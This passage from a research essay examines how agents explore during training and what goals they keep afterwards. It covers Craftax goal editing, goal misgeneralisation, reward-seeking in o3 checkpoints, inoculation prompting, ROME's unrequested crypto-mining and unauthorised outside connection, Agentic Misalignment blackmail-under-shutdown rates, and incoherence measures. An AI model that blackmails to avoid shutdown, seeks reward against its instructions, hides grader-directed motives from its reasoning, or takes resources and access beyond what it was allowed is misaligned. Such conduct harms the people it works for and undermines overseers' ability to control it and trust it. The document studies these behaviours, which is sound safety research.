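L × distance threshold × number of mistakes

If one number describes each situation and T is a million, the algorithm sets the threshold at 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it makes about 32 mistakes, and the added risk is roughly 0.03L.

The bound on questions is less encouraging. With n numbers per situation, and with the same simplification, the share of steps with a question is about

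T^(−1/(2n + 2))

For a million steps, this is 3% when n is 1 but 53% when n is 10. Getting it down to 1% takes 10⁸ steps when n is 1 and 10⁴⁴ when n is 10. This is only an upper bound, but a robot's camera image contains far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem.

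At least two regret guarantees exist for agents that ask for help in environments with traps, one by Kosoy and one by Maillard and colleagues, both from 2019. Both cover only a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about every state. Kosoy's agent can learn to act optimally even if its mentor does not, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

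*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) takes a more practical approach for robots. Its algorithm learns to detect and avoid states that the robot cannot leave without help, such as when its arm has pushed an object off the table. Unlike the theoretical agents, this robot can recover from such mistakes if someone is there to help, for example by putting the object back.

### Doing nothing as an alternative

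An agent without a mentor may be able to stay safe by declining to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that already has a policy for familiar situations. In each round, the agent can either follow that policy, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount, or abstain and earn 0. Similar situations give similar rewards, so the possible loss grows as situations become less like those the agent knows.

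They prove that an agent that always acts on its first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. If every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret approaches 0, because the agent has no safe way to find out whether its policy works there. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting in any part of that region where the results show harm. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds ahead. If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the algorithm's average regret approaches 0, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

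This model has no trap states, because an action never affects which situation comes next. It also requires that abstaining always be safe. That is reasonable for a program that recommends treatments and can leave a case to a doctor, but not for a self-driving car in the fast lane, which cannot safely do nothing.

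## What an agent keeps from the goals it was trained on

A mentor, or the option of doing nothing, can protect an agent while it explores. Once exploration ends, designers who used a substitute objective expect the agent to pursue only the task. Whether it does depends partly on where the substitute is stored. The Mario agent of Pardo and colleagues learned to reach destinations with a separate network, which its designers can simply stop using. A goal-conditioned agent takes its goal as an input, which its designers can change. But if designers train a single network on one reward function and then on another, they have no separate network to remove or goal input to change. Withdrawing the first reward function stops it from changing the weights any further, but the agent keeps acting on those weights until new training alters them.

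The agent might keep only skills, such as fighting or finding its way, that it can use for other goals. It might keep pursuing one of the goals it practised. Or, after practising many goals, it might have picked up a habit of working out what currently earns reward and doing that.

### Changing an agent's goals in Craftax

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?*, a write-up from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars research programme, describes an attempt to find where a trained agent stores its goals. The agent plays Craftax, the game in which Matthews and colleagues trained a network on 512 goals at once, but unlike that network, it has no goal input. Players gather resources, craft tools and fight monsters, and many tasks depend on earlier ones. A pickaxe, for example, requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind most language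 models, with about five million weights. It learned the normal game over a billion steps of PPO, with rewards for a range of achievements.

The researcher first looked for goals in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an observation. Linear models called probes learned to predict from the activations what the agent would achieve, gather, craft or interact with next. They were accurate, but so were probes given only the raw observation. For example, an agent that has no wood and is standing next to a tree will probably collect some, whether or not it has a plan. Shifting the activations in the directions the probes had learned did not make the agent pursue other goals.

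The second attempt worked on the weights. The researcher fine-tuned the agent, meaning that it trained for a further 50 million steps, on one new reward function at a time. There were twelve of these:

- four rewarded only killing one kind of creature (cows, snails, zombies or skeletons),
- four rewarded only gathering one material (coal, iron, stone or wood),
- two rewarded only making torches or only making arrows,
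- two rewarded only placing stone on water or only placing it on lava.

A penalty on changes to the weights kept each fine-tuned network close to the original. The researcher then copied only the most-changed weights into the original agent and measured how well it did at the new goal over 1,000 episodes. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the network) was enough to match the fully fine-tuned agent.

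These weights seem to be connected to the goals. When the researcher repeated the fine-tuning for the same goal with five different sets of game worlds, many of the same weights changed most each time. If the changes were random, no weight would be expected to be among the 25,000 most changed in all five runs. Copying the weights for two goals at once, and averaging any that both sets included, mostly produced an agent that pursued both goals.

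Goals and skills were only partly separable, however. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, which takes similar skills, so the copied weights may encode both goals and skills. The researcher also found no common set of weights that could direct the agent towards an arbitrary goal, and concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which fine-tuning can strengthen, but shows no sign of long-range planning that one could redirect. Training it to gather coal, for instance, may just trigger its existing coal-gathering habits more often. Other agents may differ. Mini and colleagues (2023), whom the researcher cites, found a goal-like feature in the activations of a maze-solving agent, and changing that feature altered where the agent went.

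The experiment is good evidence that skills carry over. Fine-tuning took a twentieth as many steps as the original training and required few changes, so the agent must have reused most of its skills at surviving and getting around. But the new goals were not very different from the original ones, since ten of them matched things the agent already earned reward for in the normal game, and placing stone on water or lava helps it move around. The penalty on changes also favored a small adjustment, so the result does not show that ordinary training stores goals so compactly.

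The write-up reports how well the altered agents did at the new goals, but not how well they still played the normal game. The researcher also didn't restore the normal rewards after fine-tuning to see how quickly and completely the tendency to kill cows would fade. That would be the most direct test of whether a substitute objective disappears once designers withdraw it.

### Keeping the skills and pursuing the wrong goal

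An agent can also learn to pursue a goal that its designers never rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Their agent trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

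Langosco and colleagues also offer a way to distinguish this from a simple failure. They compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. One is that it is pursuing some reward function R, and the other is that it is following some fixed rule d without aiming at anything:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d)

The sums cover all the reward functions and rules under consideration. An agent counts as having misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward but its paths are on average more probable under the first explanation. Computing these sums is impractical for a large network, so the researchers checked the definition in a small grid world.

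In their other experiments, the wrong goals took several forms:

- A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner.
- An agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It learned in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

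The last case most closely resembles a substitute objective that an agent keeps pursuing after it stops being useful. Collecting keys had only ever been a step towards the reward, but the agent kept collecting them when doing so no longer helped.

This kind of failure requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a simpler or more frequent sign of success that correlates with the real goal during training but not later. Even then, the agent may not have learned a single goal. In the CoinRun agent, the component that chose actions and the component that estimated values had learned different stand-ins for the coin. The agent was also not completely indifferent to the coin, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

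Varying the goal's location during training largely fixes the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level then went for coins placed anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept using location as a guide until the cheese had been placed across quite a large region.

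Substitute objectives that change often can supply this variety. An agent that gets a new destination in every episode cannot do well by always going to the same place, so it has to learn to use its goal input. But it can still become attached to something the practice goals have in common. In the nine-by-nine room with two features, the best square under a random reward function was almost always a corner. An agent trained only on those functions might learn to go to corners, and might still go to one when its designers wanted it in the middle of the room. It would have no reason to find out which of the two they meant, a kind of search that Hubinger called objective exploration.

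### Comparing the harm with that of plain failure

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation might be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an agent that has lost its skills can cause harm only by accident, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

This resembles the 2016 warning about coherent exploration, except that the designers now believe exploration has ended. The relative danger again depends on how close the hazard is, since a robot that loses its balance beside a staircase may well do more damage than one that walks steadily to the wrong room. The experiments do not measure this difference, because the worst outcome in CoinRun is a poor score.

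A lasting attachment also spreads harm differently from a goal that keeps changing. In the 21-cell corridor with a trap at one end, a competent agent that draws a new destination for each of 50 episodes has a 91% chance of reaching the trap at least once:

1 − (20/21)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.91

An agent that picks one of the 21 destinations at random and keeps it has a 1/21 chance, or about 5%, of ever going to the trap. An agent that keeps changing destinations is more likely to go there eventually, so changing goals is much more dangerous if the trap destroys the agent. If the trap only does some damage on each visit, the average damage is the same for both kinds of agent, but one in 21 of the agents that keep their destination goes to the trap in every episode. Designers would quickly notice this if it happened during training, whereas the CoinRun agent's fault was hidden because it behaved perfectly until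 the coin moved.

### Pursuing whatever earns reward

A general habit of pursuing reward is harder to detect, because it produces the intended behaviour whenever the designers reward what they want. Most of the evidence comes from language models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as writing a program, and a grader, usually an automated process, scores the result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

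The researchers test for this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents that give them opposite beliefs. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learns the reverse. Both then face the same situation, in which the model can complete a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers did not put the claims in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised the situation as a test.

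Højmark and colleagues used checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run that improved the abilities of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. These checkpoints had received no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief made a difference of 16 percentage points early in the run and 78 points late in the run. There were also 14 coding tests with beliefs about trivial matters of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, so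 the trend is unlikely to be simply the result of later checkpoints absorbing the documents better.

In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts but mentioned the grader in 30% to 32%, so someone reading only their reasoning would have missed some of this behavior.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, illustrates the difference with a game-playing agent that steered its boat in circles to collect points. The agent was hacking its reward but had no concept of a grader. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming test because the grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it. The two can reinforce each other. Højmark and colleagues found that beliefs about the grader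 shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and by 86 points in a version trained to hack rewards.

By this definition, the Mario agent cannot be a reward-seeker, however many destinations it practises, because nothing suggests that it represents how anyone scores it. A goal-conditioned agent's comparable habit is to follow its goal input, which is what its designers want. A language model can form beliefs about the scoring process, and those beliefs may conflict with its instructions.

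Such a model also has no clear target once the grader is gone. Højmark and colleagues point out that its behaviour is then no longer tied to what its developers want. A model may also seek approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. It would then have no reason to please graders who can no longer affect it. Its motive is similar to that of a planner that tries to prevent a switch of objective it foresees. Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in pursuit of a high score. Presumably nobody had rewarded this during training, so Meinke attributes the behaviour to a general pursuit of reward.

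It is unclear how widespread the habit is. Meinke says that models now become reward-seeking "pretty convergently", but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. One attempt, made during a course, does not refute the o3 result, and the two models differ in too many ways to say what caused the discrepancy. But it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, or at least not enough for this test to detect.

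### Why varied training might favour the habit

An agent could in principle earn high rewards by learning what works in each training environment, without ever thinking about graders. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when thinking about reward would prevail over these environment-specific approaches. In the model, the agent uses one approach or the other in each attempt at a task. Training makes the more successful approach more common, and an approach also improves faster the more often the agent uses it. Some of what the agent learns in one environment carries over to others.

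A simple calculation shows why variety could matter. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. In a single environment, a local trick and a general habit can each get up to 10,000 attempts' worth of practice. Now divide the same attempts equally among 100 environments. A trick that works in only one of them gets at most 100 attempts. If a tenth of the practice at the general habit carries over from each environment to every other, the habit gets the equivalent of

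100 + 99 × 100 × 0.1 = 1,090 attempts

in each. The extra variety has not given the habit more practice than before, but it has taken much more away from its competitors.

In the toy model's simulations, reward-seeking could take over even when it was very rare at the start, if there were enough different environments. The rarer it was, the more environments this took, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives some advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do. The model also treats every attempt as either purely reward-seeking or purely local skill, and assumes that improving at a task through local skills does not help a reward-seeker do it, which *Physics of RL* describes as probably unrealistic.

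One reader also objected in the comments that if reward-seeking only works on top of local skill, a network might do better to improve that skill than to devote resources to both. Another objection was that arithmetic is also useful in many environments but isn't reward-seeking. Training in a variety of environments should therefore favour many general abilities, most of which designers would welcome.

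*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, provides a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward. The o3 experiment did not test this prediction, because it followed a single run over time and did not compare varied training with uniform training. A test would train models on different numbers of environments with the same amount of computing, then measure how much each model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader.

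If the prediction is right, varying the tasks and rewards could keep an agent from holding on to one practice goal but encourage a habit that is harder to notice. Moving the coin around stops the agent from learning to head for the end of the level, because "go to the coin" is then the simplest rule that works everywhere. With enough different tasks and rewards, the simplest such rule may be to find out what the grader will reward.

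The evidence is strongest for retained skill, since both the Craftax agent and the agents with misgeneralised goals clearly kept their skills. Attachment to one goal is also well established, but mainly in small games where training had failed to separate the intended goal from something that went with it. Results from o3 give substantial support for the general habit, but a replication on Olmo failed, and the theoretical argument still needs testing. None of these studies used a substitute objective for exploration and then withdrew it, so they show what can remain after training but not how often it remains after this kind of exploration.

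The habit may also take forms other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training could favour equally, because they all lead to behaviour that scores well. The paper also says it is far from certain that such motives will arise, especially if designers use a technique called inoculation prompting.

### Telling the model that the practice goal is allowed

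Inoculation prompting means explicitly requesting an unwanted behaviour in the training prompts. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used it while fine-tuning language models on examples that included bad behaviour. To keep a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, for example, they changed the training prompts to request code that works only on the given test cases. Across four settings, the models learned less of the bad behaviour without learning substantially less of the desired skills. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before fine-tuning also gave better protection when used in training.

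A plausible explanation is that a model trained on cheating in response to ordinary prompts may learn to cheat by default, but if the prompts ask for cheating, it can learn to cheat when asked and otherwise behave much as before. The random vector z plays a similar role in Random Latent Exploration. The policy is given the current z, so it can link an unusual reward to that vector.

Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training on open reward hacking increased misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. They say that inoculation prompting can partly counteract this by bringing the rewarded behaviour closer to the intended one. Clearly labelling a substitute objective as temporary might therefore help keep the agent from mistaking it for a permanent goal.

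Wichers and colleagues trained models on examples that already existed, whereas a model exploring in reinforcement learning produces its own. A prompt that permits cheating may therefore make the model cheat more often during training, which is a serious problem if its actions have real effects.

The label can also become a trigger for misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misbehaviour until something in the context brings it out. Inoculated models still misbehaved under some system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). Designers who test such a model only with ordinary prompts could conclude that the practice goal is gone, so they would also need to test it with prompts like those it saw in training.

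## Language-model agents: exploration in training and assigned goals

During reinforcement learning, a language model learns from its own attempts, which depend on how it explores. Most language models explore by choosing words at random. This can produce long, purposeful plans, including harmful ones, even though it resembles the action noise of an epsilon-greedy agent.

### Choosing tokens at random

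A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each new token is an action. The reward usually comes only at the end, for instance when a program checks the final answer to a maths problem. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the chance of sampling a correct solution therefore falls exponentially with the number of steps the solution requires.

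The model gives every possible next token a score z. A setting called the temperature, τ, determines how these scores become probabilities:

p = exp(z / τ) / (sum of exp(z / τ) over all tokens)

For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

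Training works against this variety. As the model learns which answers earn a reward, it puts more and more probability on a few tokens, and it may stop trying alternatives before it has found the best one. Designers often counter this by adding a bonus for entropy to the training objective:

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy H is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Yang and colleagues describe mixed evidence for this bonus, since models have reached strong results both with and without it. One difficulty is that entropy is high where the model decides what to do next and low where it carries out a step it has already chosen, so a bonus on every token is an inefficient way to encourage new approaches.

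### How a random token becomes a plan

The model draws each token separately, but the probabilities depend on the text it has already written. If it happens to write "Suppose the opposite is true", most of what follows will probably belong to a proof by contradiction.

The corridor with 20 cells on each side shows how much this matters. An agent that tosses a coin at every step reaches a given end in 20 steps about once in a million attempts. Suppose instead that the agent tosses a coin for its first move only, and then continues in the same direction with a probability of 99% at each step. Its chance of reaching that end is

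0.5 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.41

Every step is still random, but the first one largely determines the rest. Bootstrapped DQN gets a similar effect by following one head for a whole episode. A language model continues its own earlier text, so nobody has to program this persistence.

The distinction between noise and purpose is therefore less clear for language models than for agents in a grid. A random choice of token can amount to a random choice of goal, which the model then pursues competently. But this doesn't happen reliably. Yang and colleagues warn that a model may produce many variations of a solution that all follow the same strategy, so a higher temperature may change the wording but not the plan.

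Large training runs also make rare plans likely to occur. If a model starts a harmful plan in one attempt out of 100,000, it will start it about ten times in a run of a million attempts. An epsilon-greedy agent would hardly ever get past the first few steps of a long plan, but a capable language model may well finish it. If the plan earns a high reward, training will make it more common.

### A curiosity bonus with a cap

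Since 2025, researchers have also given language models novelty rewards, which requires them to decide what counts as new in a piece of writing. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting how often a model had produced each kind of answer, but their method sorted most answers into the same few groups. They then used the model's surprise at its own answer. For an answer of T tokens, this is

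B = −(1/T) Σ log p(token, given the text before it)

B is zero if the model was certain of every token, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. The model's total reward is

r + ω × min(|r| / κ, αB)

Here r is the task reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The weight ω changes during training, α scales the surprise, and κ sets the cap. Dai and colleagues used α = 1 and κ = 3, so with ω at 1 the bonus never exceeds a third of a point. Four invented answers show the effect, where "typical probability" is the geometric mean over the tokens:

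| Answer | Typical probability | B | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and surprising | 0.6 | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| Correct and familiar | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Wrong and surprising | 0.6 | 0.51 | −0.67 |
| Wrong and familiar | 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.89 |

The model gains most from correct answers it would rarely have given, and loses most from confident mistakes. An entropy bonus can't make this distinction, because it depends on the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have chosen, not on the one it chose. Yang and colleagues note that a model can inflate this kind of bonus with incoherent text. The cap also limits that incentive, because further surprise adds no reward once B reaches a third.

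The cap gives less protection on problems the model cannot yet solve. Dai and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, which generated eight answers to each problem and compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Without the bonus, if four of the eight answers are correct, A is 1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, A is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the bonus then brings four of the wrong answers to −0.7 and the other four to −0.9, the average is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so A is again 1 or −1. The bonus now affects training as strongly as correctness did, because GRPO magnifies small differences. Yardımcı's robot had a similar weakness on tasks it had never completed.

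Dai and colleagues also gave PPO a value function with up to 16 heads and added a bonus where the heads disagreed. Bootstrapped DQN ignores such disagreement while it explores, but here the model earns extra for it. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tested it on four sets of maths problems. Two of the sets came from the AIME, an American competition. The scores are percentages:

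| Training method | Average of four tests | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.2 | 20.8 | 21.0 |
| GRPO with surprise bonus | 50.6 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| PPO | 46.5 | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| PPO with 16 heads | 48.6 | 20.5 | 20.0 |

These gains are modest. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so 2.5 points is less than one extra problem per attempt. The chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem at least once in 16 tries rose more, from 41.9% to 48.5%, as one would expect if the bonus widened the range of approaches. Timing also mattered. With the surprise bonus at full strength throughout training, the average was 48.2, no better than without it. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early and then removed it abruptly. Ma and colleagues also phased out their reward noise well before training ended.

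### Is sampling a form of curiosity?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object to calling methods like CDE curious. When people use a language model, its weights are normally fixed. Raising the temperature, searching through several answers or adding a memory of past attempts changes how someone samples from the model or what text it receives, but not how the model turns text into predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that current language-model agents explore stochastically.

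They would reserve "curiosity" for an agent that

- predicts how its environment will respond to its actions,
- improves those predictions during the episode,
- chooses actions partly for what they will teach it,
- keeps what it has learned after the observations drop out of its context window, the text it can read at one time.

An agent with open-ended curiosity would also choose its own questions. In one example, a curious agent investigating a new material would work out which experiment best distinguishes between its hypotheses, run it, and use the result to choose the next experiment, rather than generate many hypotheses and test them in arbitrary order.

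CDE fails the first condition because its surprise bonus measures the model's own writing. This criticism applies less to the version with several heads, because those heads predict an answer's reward, which is at least a fact about something outside the text.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a language model may satisfy the first two conditions by learning from what it reads during a task. But they argue that the agent still doesn't choose actions for what they would reveal, and that it loses the knowledge when the text leaves its context. They also accept that reinforcement learning changes the weights, but these changes normally come between episodes, too late to guide the current one.

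The definition is strict enough that RND would arguably fail it too, since its predictor learns a meaningless function of the screen. Yet RND found most of the rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, so a method can explore well without being curious in this sense. The definition can be met, however. Amayuelas and colleagues cite WorldLLM, which keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment behaves and looks for events that the hypotheses fail to predict.

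An agent that only samples its actions is safer in some ways than one that chooses them for what they would teach it. A curious agent would have a reason to approach whatever it understood least, much as the RND agent kept returning to the skull. But an agent that only samples may still stumble into a dangerous plan and carry it out.

### Unrequested actions while training ROME

Something like this may have happened to ROME, an open-source agent from the Chinese company Alibaba that writes and runs code. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the incident. Early one morning, a firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times in several training runs. When they compared the firewall's records with their own logs, the suspicious traffic matched episodes in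 which the agent was using tools and running code.

The agent used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. In one case it also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, which could have weakened the developers' control over the agent. None of this was requested in a prompt or required by the tasks.

The developers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. Computing power and outside access help with many goals, as instrumental convergence would suggest, but the developers do not show what goal the agent was pursuing, if any. Their account of the incident includes no figures for how often it happened and no evidence that it increased the agent's reward. Alternatively, the model may have learned about such actions from its training text, and random sampling may occasionally have started one, which the model then completed.

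Under either explanation, the harm depended on coherent behaviour, since independent random keystrokes would practically never set up a working mining program. The incident shows that exploration in training can do real harm when the environment is a company's computer network, which does not return to its starting state after each episode. It does not test substitute objectives, because the developers had not given the agent one. The first sign of trouble came from a firewall rather than from the training statistics.

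The developers responded by writing tasks with hidden opportunities to misbehave, along with examples of how to complete them safely. More practice at ordinary tasks might not have been enough. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save notes on past tasks and consult them later, while their weights stay fixed. The notes came only from harmless tasks, yet all seven models became more likely to carry out harmful requests. On one set of such requests to a web-browsing agent, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

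Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the content of the notes, which describe how to complete tasks but rarely when to refuse. In a similar experiment where the agents kept adding notes as they worked, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51%, but it was only 38% when the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

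### Goals given by instruction

Developers can also give a language model a goal by writing it in the prompt, much like changing the goal input of a goal-conditioned agent. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested what models would do when someone threatened such a goal. According to The Decoder, the study covered 16 leading models from several companies. Each model worked as an email agent in a simulated company, where it had access to sensitive information and could send messages without approval.

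In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the emails that a manager is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Nobody tells the model to do anything malicious. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, describes the trigger as a threat to the model's goals or existence. A news report, *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* (2025), gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80% for GPT-4.1.

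A shutdown also prevents the model from achieving whatever goal the company gave it, so these rates alone cannot show whether a model was defending its goal or avoiding shutdown more generally. Separating the two requires comparing versions of the scenario that differ only in whether the model's goal conflicts with the company's plans, and versions that differ only in whether the model faces a shutdown.

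The scenario was also contrived. According to that news report, Anthropic designed the test so that blackmail was the model's last resort, whereas in a real company it could first try to persuade people. The rates therefore measure how often models resort to blackmail when they have almost no other option, not how often they would choose it from a normal range of options. Anthropic said it had not seen this behaviour in real deployments. Claude also misbehaved less when its output described the situation as a test than when it described the situation as real. This weakens the suggestion that the models were just acting out an obvious fiction, though a model's statements about its situation are only a rough guide to what determines its behaviour.

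Newer Claude models no longer do this. The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on this evaluation. Training that combined explanations of principles with examples of good behaviour had worked better than examples alone. Anthropic still treated the problem as unsolved.

A perfect score on a well-known test is limited evidence about how a model behaves in other situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The training seems to have removed the blackmail, but models can still purposefully do harm in other ways.

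### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Such cases suggest that models can pursue a goal with some determination, but language models also often fail in ways that serve no apparent goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that the usual fear of misaligned AI assumes a superintelligent system would be extremely coherent, yet people, apparently the most intelligent animals, are often "a hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour.

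Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

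incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Their most consistent finding was that the longer a model reasoned or acted, the more its errors came from variance. This could be because harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more inconsistent, though similarly accurate.

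*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) offers a different explanation for that comparison. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. If so, the pattern comes from the questions and is weak evidence about the models.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions, but equally or somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

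Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI coherently pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI that tries to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### What the measure leaves out

A small calculation shows why that conclusion needs care. For the programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed. Suppose a task has one such test and the model passes it with probability p. The error is then 1 − p, which consists of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). The incoherence is

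p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

A model that passes 99% of the time therefore has an incoherence of 0.99, although it is reliable. A model that never passes has an incoherence of 0, even if it fails only because the task is too hard. So one can't infer confusion from high incoherence or a wrong goal from low incoherence.

RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) makes both objections and adds that the "Hot Mess" paper switches between its technical definition of "incoherent" and the word's ordinary meaning. In the comments, one of the paper's researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The researchers had not studied whether errors within a single attempt point in the same direction. Another researcher defended the main finding, arguing that wrong goals that vary between copies of a model and over time are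 still better than every copy pursuing the same wrong goal.

That defence is reasonable for a danger that requires many copies of a model to work together, but it doesn't address the 2016 warning. An agent exploring with substitute objectives can be highly coherent within each episode and still be measured as highly incoherent across episodes. Suppose an agent should stay in the middle of the 21-cell corridor but walks to a random destination in each episode. Its destinations are spread evenly on both sides, so its average position is correct and its bias is zero. All its error is variance, which gives it an incoherence of 1, the highest possible value. Yet it walks straight to its destination in every episode, and in one out of 21 episodes it walks into the trap.

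The findings are also less reassuring about goals that designers chose themselves. Hägele and colleagues distinguish a model's failure to pursue its training objective from a mistake in the objective, and worry that mistakes in the objective will make up most of the error as models become more capable. They think their results make research on badly specified goals and reward hacking relatively more important. A substitute objective differs from the intended one by design, so as an agent gets better at pursuing it, a larger share of the agent's error will come from the objective.

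### How long agents can stay on a task

RobertM also objects that AI companies are putting considerable effort into agents that can reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. In the comments, the researcher who defended the main finding replies that this objection confuses how often models fail with what their failures look like.

To see what such reliability requires, suppose an agent is equally likely to fail during each hour's worth of work. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it has a 50% chance of failing in any given hour. To complete half of all eight-hour tasks, it must lower that chance to

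1 − 0.5^(1/8) ≈ 8.3%

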